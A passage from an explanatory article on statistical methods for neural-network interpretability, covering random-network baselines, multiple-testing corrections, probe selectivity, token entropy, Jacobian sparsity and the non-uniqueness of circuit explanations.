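With 100 random networks, p can't fall below 0.0099, however far the trained network outscores them, so a paper should also report the size of the effect. The simplest effect size is the difference in score, which is 0.06 if the trained network scores 0.86 and the random ones average 0.80. Dividing this difference by the standard deviation of the random scores gives a standardised effect, z. If the standard deviation is 0.02, z is 3.

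A large z doesn't always mean a large difference. In the final layers of the place-name experiment, training improved R² only modestly, but z was about 25 because the random networks hardly differed from one another. The size of an effect also depends on the baseline. On the film reviews, the effects were large compared with guessing but much smaller compared with random networks.

A study that scores 12 layers runs 12 tests. If nothing was learned and the tests are independent, there is a 46% chance that at least one layer passes at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/12, or 0.0042. With 100 random networks, the lowest possible p is 0.0099, so no layer could meet that threshold. A study would need at least 239 random networks for a layer to meet it.

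The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. It ranks the p-values from lowest to highest and compares the one at rank k with 0.05 × k/12. A single layer with p = 0.0099 still fails, because its threshold is 0.0042. But if three layers have that value, the threshold at rank three is 0.0125 and all three pass.

Neither correction accounts for choices that a paper does not report. If a team tries ten sparsity levels and reports only the best score, a fair comparison also uses the best of ten scores for each random network. The same applies to a circuit chosen from hundreds of searches.

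### Which unit to resample

The test against random networks concerns only one trained network, so it can't show that another training run with the same objective would do as well. Researchers often use the bootstrap to estimate how much a result might vary. They draw many new samples from their data, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the result for each. The spread of these results gives a confidence interval.

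The variation a confidence interval covers depends on what researchers resample. Resampling latents shows how much the average might change with other latents from the same network. Resampling texts shows how much the average depends on the choice of passages, which caused much of the variation in the reliability study by van der Ben and colleagues. A claim that an objective makes networks more interpretable is about training runs, so it requires resampling whole runs, each with its own random seed.

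Suppose a team trains five networks and scores 100 latents in each. The standard deviation is 0.15 between latents in one network and 0.03 between the networks' true averages. Treating the 500 latents as independent gives a standard error of about 0.007. The correct figure is

√(0.03²/5 + 0.15²/500) = 0.015

which is more than twice as large. Scoring more latents would hardly help, because the variation between five networks alone contributes 0.013.

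Few studies have enough runs for a significance test. Heap and colleagues repeated their experiment with five seeds, but only for their smallest model. Three runs with an interpretability objective and three without are barely enough. There are 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, so even if all three runs with the objective score higher than all three without it, the one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. With five runs of each kind, the lowest possible p-value is 1/252, or about 0.004.

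### A four-way comparison

A complete test of an interpretability objective combines the trained and untrained controls, which gives four kinds of network. The scores below are invented for illustration:

| | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| With the objective's constraint | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Without it | 0.78 | 0.76 |

Among the trained networks, the constraint raises the score from 0.78 to 0.86, a raw gain of 0.08. Among the untrained ones, it raises the score from 0.76 to 0.80, so a gain of 0.04 appears without any training. Subtracting this leaves 0.04 that depends on learning:

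(0.86 − 0.78) − (0.80 − 0.76) = 0.04

The remainder is less certain than any of the four scores, because it combines all their errors. If each score is an average with a standard error of 0.015, as in the earlier example, the remainder has a standard error of 0.03. A remainder of 0.04 could then easily be due to chance.

The subtraction also assumes that the constraint by itself adds the same amount to a trained network's score as to an untrained one's. Whether this holds depends partly on the scale. If the scores are probabilities, converting them to log-odds, which stretches differences near 1, reduces the share of the gain that appears without training from 50% to 42%.

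Subtracting the untrained network's gain from the trained network's gain can be meaningless when scores are near their maximum. Suppose the maximum score is 1 and the constraint raises the untrained network's score from 0.90 to 0.97. If the trained network scores 0.95 without the constraint, it can gain at most 0.05, so the difference is at most −0.02 even for a perfect objective.

The two trained networks should predict about equally well, and all four networks need the same scoring on the same texts. The untrained network "with the objective" is easy to define when the objective is a hard constraint, such as keeping eight neurons active or one weight in a thousand nonzero. A penalty in the loss has no effect on a network that never trains, so the closest control is a copy of the trained, penalised network with its weights shuffled. This keeps some of what the penalty produced, such as the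 number of zeros.

The positions of the zeros in the control also matter. If the control keeps the zeros where training left them, it retains some learned structure, and subtracting its score removes part of the real gain. If it places them at random, it may miss wiring patterns that make units easy to describe regardless of the weights. Running both versions would show how much the placement affects the result.

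Even a sound subtraction compares only averages, which can hide the difference between single-word latents and more complex ones. Researchers have therefore also looked for measures that respond more directly to learning.

### Selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) were concerned that a probe might learn a task itself instead of revealing what a network had learned. They gave each probe a second task with random answers. For part-of-speech tagging, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of 45 tags, which it kept wherever it appeared, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. Because the assignments follow no rule, the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

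They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes looked equally good on the real tags. The large probe also learned the random tags almost perfectly, so its accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Selectivity changed the ranking of ELMo's layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify the word more easily from the first layer, which makes memorising easier.

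Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that the network encodes the property, and treat low selectivity as inconclusive because the probe may have relied on something else. Selectivity should also help to separate trained from untrained networks. With random embeddings, nouns are no more similar to each other than to verbs, so the real tags should be only slightly easier to learn than random ones, and any advantage would come from neighbouring words. However, good embeddings are enough to produce high selectivity, so a high score doesn't show that the later layers learned anything.

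*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether accuracy on the control task reflects only the probe. Its method, which probes a model through a prompt, reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, though other evidence in the paper suggested the opposite. The random tags depend on the word's identity, so the control task is easier when the network represents words clearly. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe's capacity to memorise and how clearly the network represents each word.

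The control also has to match the shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help the model succeed when inserted elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising position. One control gives every position a fixed random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so position can't help tell those states apart. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled version, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

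A similar control would suit SAE latents, where the obvious shortcut is to describe a latent by the word it responds to. A researcher could score each description only on passages that contain that word, with the latent active in half of them. A description that just names the word would then score at chance, but if a latent responds to "stop" only after "don't", a description that includes this context could still score well.

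### Token entropy

To calculate a latent's token entropy, Heap and colleagues took the passages that activated it most, added up its activation on each token, and converted the totals into shares. If p is a token's share, the entropy is

H = −Σ p log p

where the sum covers all the tokens. A latent that is active only on "tasks" has an entropy of 0. One whose activity is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3, with logarithms to base 2.

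In the trained Pythia models, average token entropy rose from layer to layer, which fits the idea that later layers represent features that are less specific to particular words. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise like this. Token entropy therefore showed a difference that the average auto-interpretability scores did not show.

High entropy alone is no sign of learning, though. The noise-fed model, whose latents scored near chance, had high entropy in every layer.

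Entropy and score are more informative together. In the randomised versions of Pythia-6.9B, latents with higher entropy generally had worse descriptions. The trained model also had high-entropy latents, active on many different tokens, with accurate descriptions. A study of an interpretability objective could set thresholds for both measures in advance, report the share of latents above both, and compare it with the share in untrained controls.

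Entropy would miss some learned features. A latent that fires only on "stop" after "don't" has an entropy of 0, even though it depends on context. Heap and colleagues describe entropy as a preliminary and indirect measure of how abstract a feature is.

### Jacobian sparsity

Selectivity and entropy describe what activations represent at one point in a network. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) measured how a layer turns one set of features into another. They trained one SAE on the input of an MLP layer and another on its output. They then calculated how much each active output latent would change if each active input latent changed slightly. The Jacobian is the table of these slopes. If most slopes are near zero, each output latent depends on only a few input latents, which makes the computation easier to trace.

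They added the slopes to the training loss of the two SAEs:

L = input error + output error + (λ/k²) × sum of |slopes|

Here k is the number of active latents in each SAE. The full table would have about a billion entries per token, but with k = 32, only 32 × 32 = 1,024 can be nonzero. This made the method practical, and training the pair took about twice as long as training one ordinary SAE.

With a moderate λ, far fewer slopes were large, while reconstruction was only slightly worse and auto-interpretability scores were about the same. Farnik and colleagues then repeated the experiment on transformers with random weights. The trained models had sparser Jacobians than the random ones, by a fairly small margin with ordinary SAEs and a much larger one with the penalty.

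This is a real example of the four-way comparison, with the penalty applied to the SAEs instead of the network. If the penalty could create sparse connections anywhere, it should have worked about as well on the random transformers. It helped much more on the trained ones, which suggests training produced connections that the SAEs could separate.

A slope describes only the effect of a small change, so Farnik and colleagues also tested larger ones. They reduced input latents by 1, compared with a typical active value of 2.5. For 97.7% of pairs, the output changed by almost exactly the amount the slope predicted. The method covers only MLP layers, one at a time. The main comparison counts slopes above fixed thresholds, so a difference in the overall size of the activations could affect the result.

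Jacobian sparsity would be harder to interpret in a weight-sparse transformer, because an MLP with few connections may have a sparse Jacobian even if its weights are random. The measure would still need an untrained control with the same connections.

### When several explanations fit

A low p-value can rule out that an explanation fits no better than it would in a random network, but not that a different explanation fits equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a tiny network whose input X is either 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1, so the output always equals X.

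If a researcher sets B to zero, A still produces the right output every time, so a circuit containing only A looks like a complete explanation. A circuit containing only B looks equally good. Preferring the smallest circuit or testing more inputs doesn't distinguish the two, because they are the same size, play identical roles and always produce the right output.

Other interventions can distinguish these explanations. If the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that only B matters predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the explanation that only A matters. Only the circuit with both units predicts every result. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

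Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the candidate explanations in networks small enough for an almost complete search. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that performed the task perfectly by themselves. The circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, where an interpretation assigns a logic gate to every neuron. They also searched the network for places that behaved, under intervention, like the intermediate steps of two algorithms for XOR. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

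As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Sparsity did not narrow the explanations to one. These are toy networks, and large language models may behave differently, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge. But they still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

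The number of explanations also depends on how flexible the method is. Researchers often test an algorithm by swapping part of a network's activations between two inputs and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. To find the part to swap, they train a map, usually linear, that rearranges the activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task can match any network that solves it. The proof's main assumptions are that every layer retains all the information about the input, and that for any possible output, each layer has some setting of its activations that produces it. Under these assumptions, a complicated enough map can carry out the algorithm itself.

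The experiments went further than the proof because they included networks that couldn't do the task. The task was to complete sentences such as "Ana and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to" with the correct name, in this case Ana. With a powerful nonlinear map, Sutter and colleagues matched an algorithm for this task to Pythia models with random weights, and the swaps gave the predicted answer 100% of the time. Results with linear maps followed training more closely and came near a perfect match only in the fully trained model. But linear maps sometimes did better than the model itself, so they may also have learned part of the task.

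The nonlinear map failed when the test sentences used names missing from its training data, probably because it had memorised facts about particular names. New examples with the same names would not have revealed this, so a held-out test should also change the features that a map could memorise. The robust rate for single weights also uses new text, but a sample of ordinary text may contain the same shortcuts.

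Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied formal tests to six published circuits, two built into networks by design and four found in trained transformers. Three strict tests checked whether the circuit performed as well as the whole model, whether removing it eliminated all information about the task, and whether every connection in it was needed. For the last test, they added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing a connection from one of them. Removing a real connection should have a larger effect. They applied a Bonferroni correction for the number of connections tested.

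The two built-in circuits passed every test. Of the four circuits that researchers had found in trained models, one passed two tests, one passed a single test and two passed none. Passes on the first two tests are weaker evidence than they appear, because a circuit passes if the data show no significant departure from the ideal, which is more likely when there is little data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would miss a real departure.

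Shi and colleagues also compared each circuit with 100 random ones. A circuit had to be more faithful than at least 96 of them to show, at the 5% significance level, that it was more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits. All four discovered circuits passed this test against random circuits of some sizes. Two of them, both found in GPT-2, passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's connections. One of these two handles sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", where the next two digits should be above 73. The researchers could remove about half of this circuit's connections without making it less faithful.
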